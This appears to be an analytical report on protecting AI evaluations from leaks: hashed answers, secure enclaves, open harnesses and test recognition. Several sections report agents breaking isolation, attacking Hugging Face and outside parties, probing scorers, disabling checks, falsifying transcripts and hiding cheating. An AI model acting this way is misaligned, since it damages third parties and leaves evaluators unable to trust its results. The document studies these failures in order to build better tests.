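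In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed that a competitor could inflate its leaderboard score through repeated submissions. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the competitor could submit random answers many times, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote among them. After 200 random submissions, the vote would score about 80% on average. The competitor would still score 50% on new questions, so the error would be about 30 points. For 200 models chosen in advance, the bound on the error is 21 points. Blum and Hardt proposed announcing a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old one.

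Government testing gives developers few chances to do this. A company submits a handful of models a year, usually can't choose a model's answer to a question it has never seen, and may not want a high score on a dangerous-capability test. A slower version, in which a company receives detailed results by topic for every model over several years, is more plausible. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. But detailed feedback is also one of the main benefits of testing, because a company that learns only that its safeguards failed will find it hard to fix them.

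### Agents that go looking for the test

The model under test may also try to find out how the test works. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be to understand the automatic scorer rather than to steal the answers. Agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to pass anyway.

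The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The episode suggests that hiding the answers protects only part of a test, since an agent that can already get the answer may still target the scoring software.

METR based its account of the agents' motives on their messages and written reasoning, which the investigators could only sample. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A tester who looks for leaks only in the agents' own records could therefore miss some. OpenAI was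 not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

AISI had its own incident the same month, when information leaked out of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, inviting other agents on the same challenge to work with it. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so their runs were not independent attempts at a private test. Anyone else could have found the messages too.

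None of the agents had broken out of the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. But a sandbox can also leak information. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite some precautions. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, and that it could resume most of its testing. AISI had said in August that staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead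 of granting it by default, that the monitoring would be able to block an agent's actions, and that it would add checks that tasks could be solved by the intended route. Those checks should also help keep test content secret, since the agents in both incidents had, or believed they had, a task with no legitimate solution.

AISI made these changes mainly to protect people outside the test. The changes should also make it harder for agents to look up answers or post test material online, but they make the test less realistic. AISI originally allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Without it, an agent can't read the manual for an unfamiliar program or look up a newly published flaw. Its score then measures what the model can do with the tools and knowledge the tester supplied, and may understate what a criminal could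 do with the same model.

Testers can recover some of this realism by copying common tools and documentation into the sandbox, or by allowing connections to a short list of websites. Both options favour the methods the designers thought of. Testers could also run every test offline first. If the model breaks into the network anyway, the tester has its answer and doesn't need to risk going online. If the model fails, the tester can look at where it got stuck and decide whether a web search would plausibly have helped.

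Telling agents to stay within the rules is not enough. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents can reach and giving them short-lived credentials that the tester can quickly revoke.

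### Checking for leaks and replacing questions

Suppose each use of a test carries a chance q of leaking it. The chance that the test is still private after m uses is then (1 − q)^m. If q is 5%, the test is more likely than not to have leaked after 14 uses. The real value of q is unknown and probably differs a lot between companies, but even a small risk adds up if a tester uses the same questions on every new model. The tester therefore has to keep checking whether the questions are still private.

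SecureBio keeps a second, held-out set of evaluation questions that it does not share with any outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on this set with their scores on the other questions. It also puts canary strings in its tests and looks for tasks that have leaked publicly. When it runs its private tests for companies, it doesn't give them solutions or scoring information for the main set, and it forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. It says that its procedures would still prevent harmful misuse if a company broke that agreement.

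If a tester runs questions from the second set through a company's servers, the company receives those too, so they are no longer secret. Consider again the model that scored 55% on 500 exposed questions and 40% on held-out ones, and suppose the tester has 300 held-out questions. If it used them all at once, it could reliably detect a gap of about 7 percentage points, or 2 standard errors. If it used 100 at a time, it could run three checks on fresh questions, but each could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more. Splitting the set is probably better for a tester that expects to work with the same company for years, because a single check can't detect leaks that happen afterwards.

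Some questions need to be retired regardless of the check results, including any that appear online or that every new model answers correctly. A tester might also retire a question after sending it to a company's servers a set number of times. It could then publish the retired questions that are harmless.

New questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, and a change in difficulty can look like a change in the models. The tester can measure the difference by running both sets on the same models, and this exposes neither set to a company if the tester downloads the models and runs them on its own computers. But the best downloadable models are weaker than the best closed ones, so they may fail the hardest questions in both sets, and the tester would learn little about which are harder.

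Multiple-choice questions are fairly cheap to replace. WMDP's cost roughly $50 each. Cyber ranges are harder to replace because somebody has to build and test all the machines. Changing the passwords, addresses and flags is quick and stops a model from repeating a flag it has memorised, but a model that has learned the route through the network can still follow it. To prevent that, the designers have to change the weaknesses themselves and check that the new route works.

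## Cryptographic and hardware methods for running a test without revealing it

Good test questions are expensive to replace, so researchers have looked for ways to use a test without exposing it. Hashing the reference answers lets a tester publish the questions while keeping the answer key hidden. Secure computation and secure enclaves are meant to hide both the test from the developer and the model from the tester.

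### Hashed answers

A hash function turns a text into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, but there is no practical way to work back from the code to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed using hashes in a similar way for tests of dangerous knowledge. The tester publishes each question next to the hash of its answer. Anyone with a model can ask it the question, hash the reply and check whether the two codes match.

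Even the organiser of such a test doesn't see the answers, so it holds no readable answer key that somebody could steal. Experts write the questions and send them in with hashed answers. The organiser forwards each question to the other experts, who send back their own hashed answers, and keeps the question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

An attacker can still guess answers and check each guess against the hash. Hashing offers no real protection for a four-option multiple-choice question, because the attacker needs at most four guesses. If the answer is one of a million chemical names and each hash takes one second, trying them all takes about 11.6 days on one processor, or 17 minutes on a thousand. Testers can choose a slower hash function. Bricman gives settings at which one processor core computes about one hash a minute, which would stretch the million guesses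 to nearly two years on one core, or 17 hours on a thousand. An honest tester needs far less computing time, because checking a model's answers to 500 questions takes only 500 hashes, or a little over eight hours on one core. Bricman also mixes the text of the question into each hash, so an attacker has to start the search again for every question.

Language models make guessing more efficient. An attacker can ask a model for its hundred most likely answers and check them with a hundred hashes, which takes under two hours even at the slow setting. Bricman recognised this problem and replied that a model that finds the answer within a few attempts arguably has some of the knowledge already. But the attacker would still learn from a matching hash which of the model's answers was right. The method has therefore become less safe as models have improved. Revealing only the total number of correct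 answers would not fix this, because the attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

Hashing also limits which questions a test can include. If the stored answer to a question about gloves is "butyl rubber", the reply "butyl rubber gloves" hashes to an unrelated code and gets no credit. The method suits questions with one short, standard answer, such as the name of a chemical, but not the open-ended questions that AISI marks against expert guidance. A capture-the-flag task has a single exact answer, and a long random flag is practically impossible to guess, but the sensitive material is the practice machine, which hashing the flag does not hide.

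The questions stay visible, so they can still draw attention to dangerous topics. Developers can also hire experts to answer them and train a model on the results. Bricman suggests adding decoy questions on less sensitive topics to waste attackers' time, but this makes scores harder to interpret. If 90% of the questions are decoys, a model could score 90% while failing every sensitive question.

People run a hashed test on their own models, so nothing stops them from reporting a false score. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help. Such a proof would let a company show that a particular model had earned a particular score without revealing the model. Researchers are still working on this. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists zero-knowledge proofs among several possible ways to verify claims about AI systems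 without open access to their weights.

### Computing a score jointly

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers examined may have leaked test data to OpenAI's models, because the researchers used versions of the company's online service that did not rule out training on conversations. Rajore and colleagues built a free platform that offers five ways to run a test, including the usual one through the developer's online service.

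They timed three of the five on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using 5,153 passages from a test in which the model predicts each passage's last word. Each time below is the reported time per passage multiplied by 5,153.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What the two sides must trust | Time for 5,153 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's online service | Tester and developer | Developer | The developer, not to train on the questions | Not timed |
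| Tester runs an open model | Tester | Anyone | The tester, to run the test correctly | Not timed |
| Third party runs the test | Tester and third party | Developer and third party | The third party | 273 seconds |
| Secure enclave | Tester | Developer | The chip, its maker and the software inside | 276 seconds |
| Secure computation | Tester | Developer | The cryptography, and usually each other to follow the protocol | 17.6 hours |

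Secure computation lets two sides calculate a score together without revealing their private numbers to each other, and it requires no special chip or trusted third party. In a simple version, each side splits every private number into two random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side. A tester could hide the number 7 by keeping 52 and sending −45, and the developer would learn nothing from −45 alone. Both sides then calculate with the parts they hold, and they can see the score only by combining their final parts. They can add two hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word.

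This makes the method slow. Llama 2 7B took 12.3 seconds per passage, about 230 times as long as on an unprotected machine. The two computers exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes over the whole test, or 39 gigabytes per passage. They had a 24-gigabit connection. Over a 1-gigabit connection, the data transfer alone would take about 18 days. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret, and the fastest versions assume that neither side cheats during the calculation.

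A tester might accept the overhead of secure computation for a few hundred short questions to avoid trusting a chip manufacturer. The overhead would make an agent test impractical, because even if secure computation took only one second per token, an agent that used a million tokens would need more than 11 days.

The enclave was only about 1% slower than an unprotected machine and could hide the model's architecture as well as its weights. Rajore and colleagues timed just ten samples for each setup, so the exact figure is unreliable, and a much smaller model, BERT-Base, ran 18% slower. Either slowdown would be acceptable. The main question about enclaves is how much trust they require.

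### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs code on data the computer's operator cannot read, and can prove which code it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chip does this. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone at the cloud company who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

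A tester needs to know which program is running inside the enclave, because that program could copy the questions to the developer despite the encryption. The tester finds out through remote attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the system records its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a random number supplied by the tester, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The tester then compares the hashes with those of software it already trusts. If everything matches, the tester sends the questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

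Outsiders learn little from the comparison unless they can build the same software from its public source code and get an identical file. Without that, the hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. The lowest layers come from the chip manufacturer and are not public, so users have to trust them.

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections. This assumes the hardware and software have no exploitable flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites several kinds of known attacks, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Since the signed report identifies the software version, users can at least reject versions with known flaws.

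When the model is commercial, each side may want to hide some of its code as well as its data. The developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the tester's scoring code may give away its methods. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are public and cannot send data anywhere. They propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. The other side can't read the hidden code but knows that it has no way to send data out of the enclave.

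### From a public trial to a private test

In 2024, Anthropic and AISI ran the first trial of this approach with a government tester, testing GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, describes the trial as a source of useful feedback on security and ease of use. PySyft is free software for submitting, approving and running confidential code. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but neither organisation had to trust the system with anything valuable.

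Two testers took that step with Google DeepMind in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the unreleased reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. They covered subjects including weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, which it had designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

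Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the prompts and any scoring code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
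4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or test for the other to practise with.
5. Both sides upload their real material and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations, and gives its consent.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

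The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then assessed. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could not see either tester's prompts or the model's answers, and that neither tester could see the model's weights.

The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary components, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the list of approved operations did not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted these gaps. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

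These exceptions left AVERI relying heavily on Google. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the model's developer, but the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the developer. This weakened the usual argument for an enclave, which is that the cloud provider has little reason to conspire against its customer. Code that nobody outside Google had inspected also handled the prompts.

The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can keep prompts out of a developer's ordinary logs, where accidental contamination is most likely to begin. It is weaker evidence that an enclave can stop a developer determined to read them. Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the test and exposing the model. That claim is too strong, given what AVERI had to accept. Renting the enclave from another cloud company and asking an independent body to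 verify the attestation would help, but the developer would then have to send its weights to that company's machines, perhaps those of a competitor.

### What it costs

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia rather than from the pilot. Their report does not give the number of prompts, the scores or the financial cost. They found that the main obstacle was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code.

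NCC Group (2025), a security company, took 100 person-days to review the security of Private AI Compute, a different Google system that also uses attestation, with ten consultants working between April and September. A government institute with less than a week to test a new model could not repeat such a review each time. It could rely on an earlier review if the software had not changed, which is a good reason to agree on a standard enclave set-up instead of negotiating a new one for every test.

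The effort makes most sense for expensive tests that an institute wants to use many times. If each use carried a 5% chance of a leak, the chance that the test had leaked would pass 50% after 14 uses. If an enclave cut the risk per use to 0.5%, that would take 139 uses. These figures are illustrative, but even a modest improvement could save an institute from rewriting hundreds of expert questions.

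### What an enclave cannot show

An enclave protects questions only while they are inside it. Using one doesn't rule out an earlier leak through a contractor or a previous test. AVERI reduced this risk by using prompts that no model had processed, though the people who wrote them had seen them under non-disclosure agreements.

An enclave also can't show that the questions are good. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor examine a random sample. If at least 5% of the questions were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 100 would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To prevent cheating, the test's owner would first give the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each question. The commitment hides the question until the owner reveals it, and the owner can't change the question in the meantime.

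The enclave could also check the commitments to confirm that it is running the test the auditor sampled. However, the auditor would read 100 questions. That may be acceptable for a set of several thousand, but it would expose a third of a 300-question set to one more person. The auditor can also still miss a subtle mistake.

A tester also wants to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Attestation alone does not confirm this, because it identifies software, while the weights reach the enclave as data. The program would have to record a hash of the weights, and the company would have to prove that its public service runs weights with the same hash. Even then, the public product may behave differently, since companies often add instructions and filters to a model. A tester evaluating the product would have to put those in the enclave too.

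An enclave also prevents the developer from monitoring the test for misuse. The two sides could agree to run a monitoring program inside the enclave, but the developer would have to design it without knowing what the test involved.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Neither trial involved a very large model or a long agent task. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from 22 July 2025, so the model in the pilot was more than a year old, and it fitted on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors just to store its parameters. The enclave would have to extend across all of them, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues describe running tests on large groups of processors as their next milestone.

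Network access is a further problem for agent tests. The approved list protects the prompts by preventing hidden code from communicating with the outside world, but an agent in a cyber range has to communicate with many machines. A tester could keep the range on its own computers and connect it to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The developer would then need assurance that its weights could not leave through that channel. Putting the range inside the enclave would avoid this, but the tester would have to make every practice machine and hacking tool work there. If a run failed after several million tokens, the developer's engineers could not read the transcript to find out why.

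Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test highly capable models. They write that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the system would stop at once. But the attestation they describe measures each layer of software as it loads, so the tester would need another program to check for later changes while the model ran. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified parts of their transcripts during the test, and a check made only at the start would have missed this.

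## Whether publishing the harness weakens the private tests

A common argument for open security software goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who published rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a leaked key much faster than a whole cipher. Cryptographers add that publishing a design lets independent experts find its weaknesses.

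In government testing, the harness is like a cipher and the private questions are like its key. Human exams also combine a known procedure with secret questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* recommends that AI testers copy the SAT and bar exams, and Cruz and Aji similarly propose copying the mathematics olympiads.

The first version of CVE-Bench, a public test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, had secret values written into its public files, where future models might learn them in training. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the software now generates the secrets when the test starts, using a seed, a number the tester can change. Anyone can read the code that generates the secrets, but they can't predict them without the seed.

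The comparison with ciphers is limited, partly because test questions are much harder to replace than a key. A cipher also only has to hide a message's contents, whereas a harness may have to hide the fact that a test is taking place. Knowing that a message is encrypted doesn't help anyone read it, but a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour without having seen any of the questions. Steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking material such as holiday photos, is a closer comparison. It has a stricter standard, since even someone who knows the method must be unable to tell which photos contain a message. To meet that standard, a harness would have to keep a model from recognising the test even if the model had read all of the harness's source code.

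### How a harness could give a test away

Public code can determine details that the model sees. In AISI's transcript study of its private cyber tasks, the agent had five tools, including one called "submit" for checking a possible flag. If the model replied without using a tool, the software sent it a message such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". AISI published these details itself. Few ordinary users would send that message repeatedly or supply a tool for checking secret strings. File layouts and error messages can be just as distinctive.

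A popular harness also leaves more traces for models to learn from. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that useful benchmarks probably have a larger "information footprint" in public data, and that developers train models on much of the internet. Popular harnesses probably have a larger footprint too, since tutorials, bug reports and published transcripts repeat their wording. A harness that one institute wrote and never released would leave fewer traces.

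Public code could also help a developer train a model specifically to score well on the tests. Bucknall and colleagues give this risk as a reason to keep an evaluator's methods and metrics private.

How much a recognisable harness matters depends on what else reveals the test. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test. Suppose also that a request to break into a machine and find a flag is 10,000 times as common in tests as in real use, and that a certain phrase from the harness is 100 times as common. The request alone should make the model about 91% sure that it is being tested. If the two clues are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, and adding the phrase raises the probability to 99.9%. If the test imitates ordinary office work and the request reveals nothing, the phrase alone raises the probability from 0.1% to about 9%.

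These numbers are invented, but they suggest that disguising the harness does little to hide that a capture-the-flag task is a test, since the task looks like one in any software. Disguising it could matter more in a test of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage its employer's research, because such a test works best if the model believes the situation is real.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

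Models can often tell tests from real use, but the studies described here give only indirect evidence about whether publishing the harness helps them do so, because none isolates published harness code as the clue.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. However, the tests and the real conversations came from different sources and involved different tasks, so the scores don't show how much the evaluation software helped the models recognize tests.

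Some clues were in the test content, so a different harness would not have hidden them. One task asked for a business spreadsheet and added, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as clear evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as real work on the grounds that real work is also reviewed.

The style of the model's replies also affected the results. In transcripts of real use, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and all the judges found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. A study that takes its real conversations from one company's model and its tests from another's could therefore mistake a difference in style for recognition of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked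 may not think about it otherwise. That assumes the models answered honestly, which the study did not check.

Smaller models seem to rely heavily on format to recognise evaluations. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as invented websites. In the largest models, that share fell to about 60%, while the share based on recalling a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

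If this trend continues in much larger models, it has mixed implications for open harnesses. Format would matter less, but models would become better at remembering published tests and perhaps the software that runs them. This remains uncertain because the study's models were far smaller than the leading ones, and their explanations may not reflect what caused their answers.

Singh and Chaudhary also tried to disguise the tests. They rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, and the models then classified an average of 48% of them as real use. When they also changed the models' internal activity, the figure rose to 71%. A tester can rewrite prompts for any model, but changing its internal activity requires access to its weights.

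AISI came closest to separating the task from the software. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of another model's tool calls. They found Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. So they inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends and built a more realistic version of Petri that imitates it.

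The researchers then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test. When both transcripts came from scenarios about sabotaging safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the one from the original Petri over the one from AISI's more realistic version 74% of the time. The researchers also ran everyday tasks, taken from their own staff's use of Claude Code, through AISI's version. The best model picked out the test from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise in AISI's version, and the models often pointed to the high stakes.

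The public release of Petri's source code is unlikely to explain the 74% figure. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Petri came out in October, so the model probably wasn't trained on the published code. The more likely explanation is that Petri's simulations were less realistic. AISI could make them more realistic without hiding the software, although a later model trained on text about the new version might recognise it too.

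A harness can also go almost unnoticed by the models being tested. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched its agents' reasoning for signs that they knew they were in a test. Deepseek-v4-pro never mentioned a benchmark, test or experiment in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and mimo-v2.5 mentioned one in 37 of 44,240. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the study did not run the same tasks in a well-known harness for comparison.

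An institute could make that comparison itself by running one model on the same private tasks in two versions of the harness, one with the public prompts and tool names and one with private replacements that mean the same thing. If the model mentioned being tested in 20% of 200 runs with the public version and 10% of 200 with the private one, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, treating the runs as independent. To check whether the gap arose because the model had seen the public wording in training, rather than because that wording sounded artificial, the institute could repeat the comparison with a model trained before the harness came out.

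It is also unclear how much recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The company had been more worried about Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not publish full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic had used versions of these scenarios before, but they were so strange that a model might have recognised them as tests even without having seen them before.

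### What public scoring code gives away

Inspect's public code also shows how scoring works. A developer could use this to train a model to produce answers in the form a scorer expects, and an agent could look for weaknesses in the scorer during a test. Knowing how the scorer compares an answer with the target doesn't reveal the target, though. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, so an agent would have to escape the sandbox or exploit a mistake in the set-up to reach the target.

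Agents do look for such mistakes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models on its cyber tasks. It defined cheating as using a shortcut that was outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI had a language model read the transcripts and flag possible cheating, after several rounds of revision to reduce false alarms. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

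| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these as minimum rates because its monitor may have missed some attempts. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but chance could explain the differences between models next to each other in the table. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more.

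The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the intended target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

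The rates cover every kind of cheating, so they don't measure how often models probed the harness. AISI also didn't compare a public harness with a secret one. An agent with a command line can explore whatever software it finds, so hiding the source code would slow it down but might not stop it. Many of the attempts, such as web searches, didn't depend on knowing how Inspect works.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies well to evaluation harnesses. An institute should assume that capable agents will learn how the harness works, and design it so that this knowledge doesn't give them the answers. A flaw in a public scorer affects every institute that uses it until somebody fixes it, but a secret scorer may have flaws that only the agents find.

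AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and in 40% of cases GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign that it was breaking the rules. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported.

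### The CAISI transcript study

Testers also make mistakes unrelated to secrecy, and they can find some by reading old transcripts. In late 2025, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI published a study of cheating in the centre's past agent tests. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it. They looked for grader gaming and for solution contamination, their term for search-time contamination.

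*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that CAISI built with Inspect, in which several language models read each transcript. Each model received the official score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating, so missed cases are more of a concern than false alarms.

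The study covered three benchmarks. Cybench consists of public capture-the-flag tasks, SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, and the third is CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How models cheated | Logs in which cheating solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 public | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
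| SWE-bench Verified | 498 public | Looking up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 public | Disabling checks or writing code just to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| Internal CVE-Bench | 15, some public and some private | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

Of the four cases of cheating on Cybench, three were by GPT-5 and one was by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks without properly fixing the bugs. One of those bugs made a check in the program fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

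Some CVE-Bench tasks required the agent to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so an agent could pass without exploiting the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, passed by sending the server random data until it was overwhelmed.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one part of the study tried to guess Cybench flags from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but CAISI found that no guess was correct. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified. The scorer restores the original tests before grading, so the edits didn't help, and this defence works even if the agent knows about it.

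### Why the rates do not show that private tests are worse

The minimum rate CAISI reports for its non-public CVE-Bench is 16 times the minimum it reports for Cybench. This comparison can't support the claim that private tests have more faults because fewer people check them.

The internal CVE-Bench contains public tasks as well as private ones, and CAISI doesn't say which of them had the loopholes. The public benchmark had similar problems. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass some of its tasks by contacting a server directly when it was supposed to make the web application do so. In other tasks, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run. Fixing the first problem, which affected three tasks, lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and fixing the second, which affected nine, lowered them by up to 32.5%.

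The benchmarks also differ in how easy they are to cheat. An agent can solve a Cybench task only by finding a particular string, but it can crash a CVE-Bench server in many ways. If CAISI had published all of its CVE-Bench tasks and kept Cybench private, the difference might have been the same.

With only 15 tasks, a few mistakes can have a large effect. CAISI notes that several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks. If every task had the same number of runs and all the cheating occurred in three tasks, a cheating rate of only 24% on those three would produce the overall rate of 4.8%. Similar loopholes in two more of the 15 tasks would have raised the overall rate to 8%.

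CAISI also used old logs collected for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts per task varied between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified had results from five models with one attempt each, while the number of attempts varied within CVE-Bench. It would be fairer to run the same models the same number of times on CVE-Bench's public and private tasks, and count how many tasks in each group had a loophole.

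### Faults that outsiders can find

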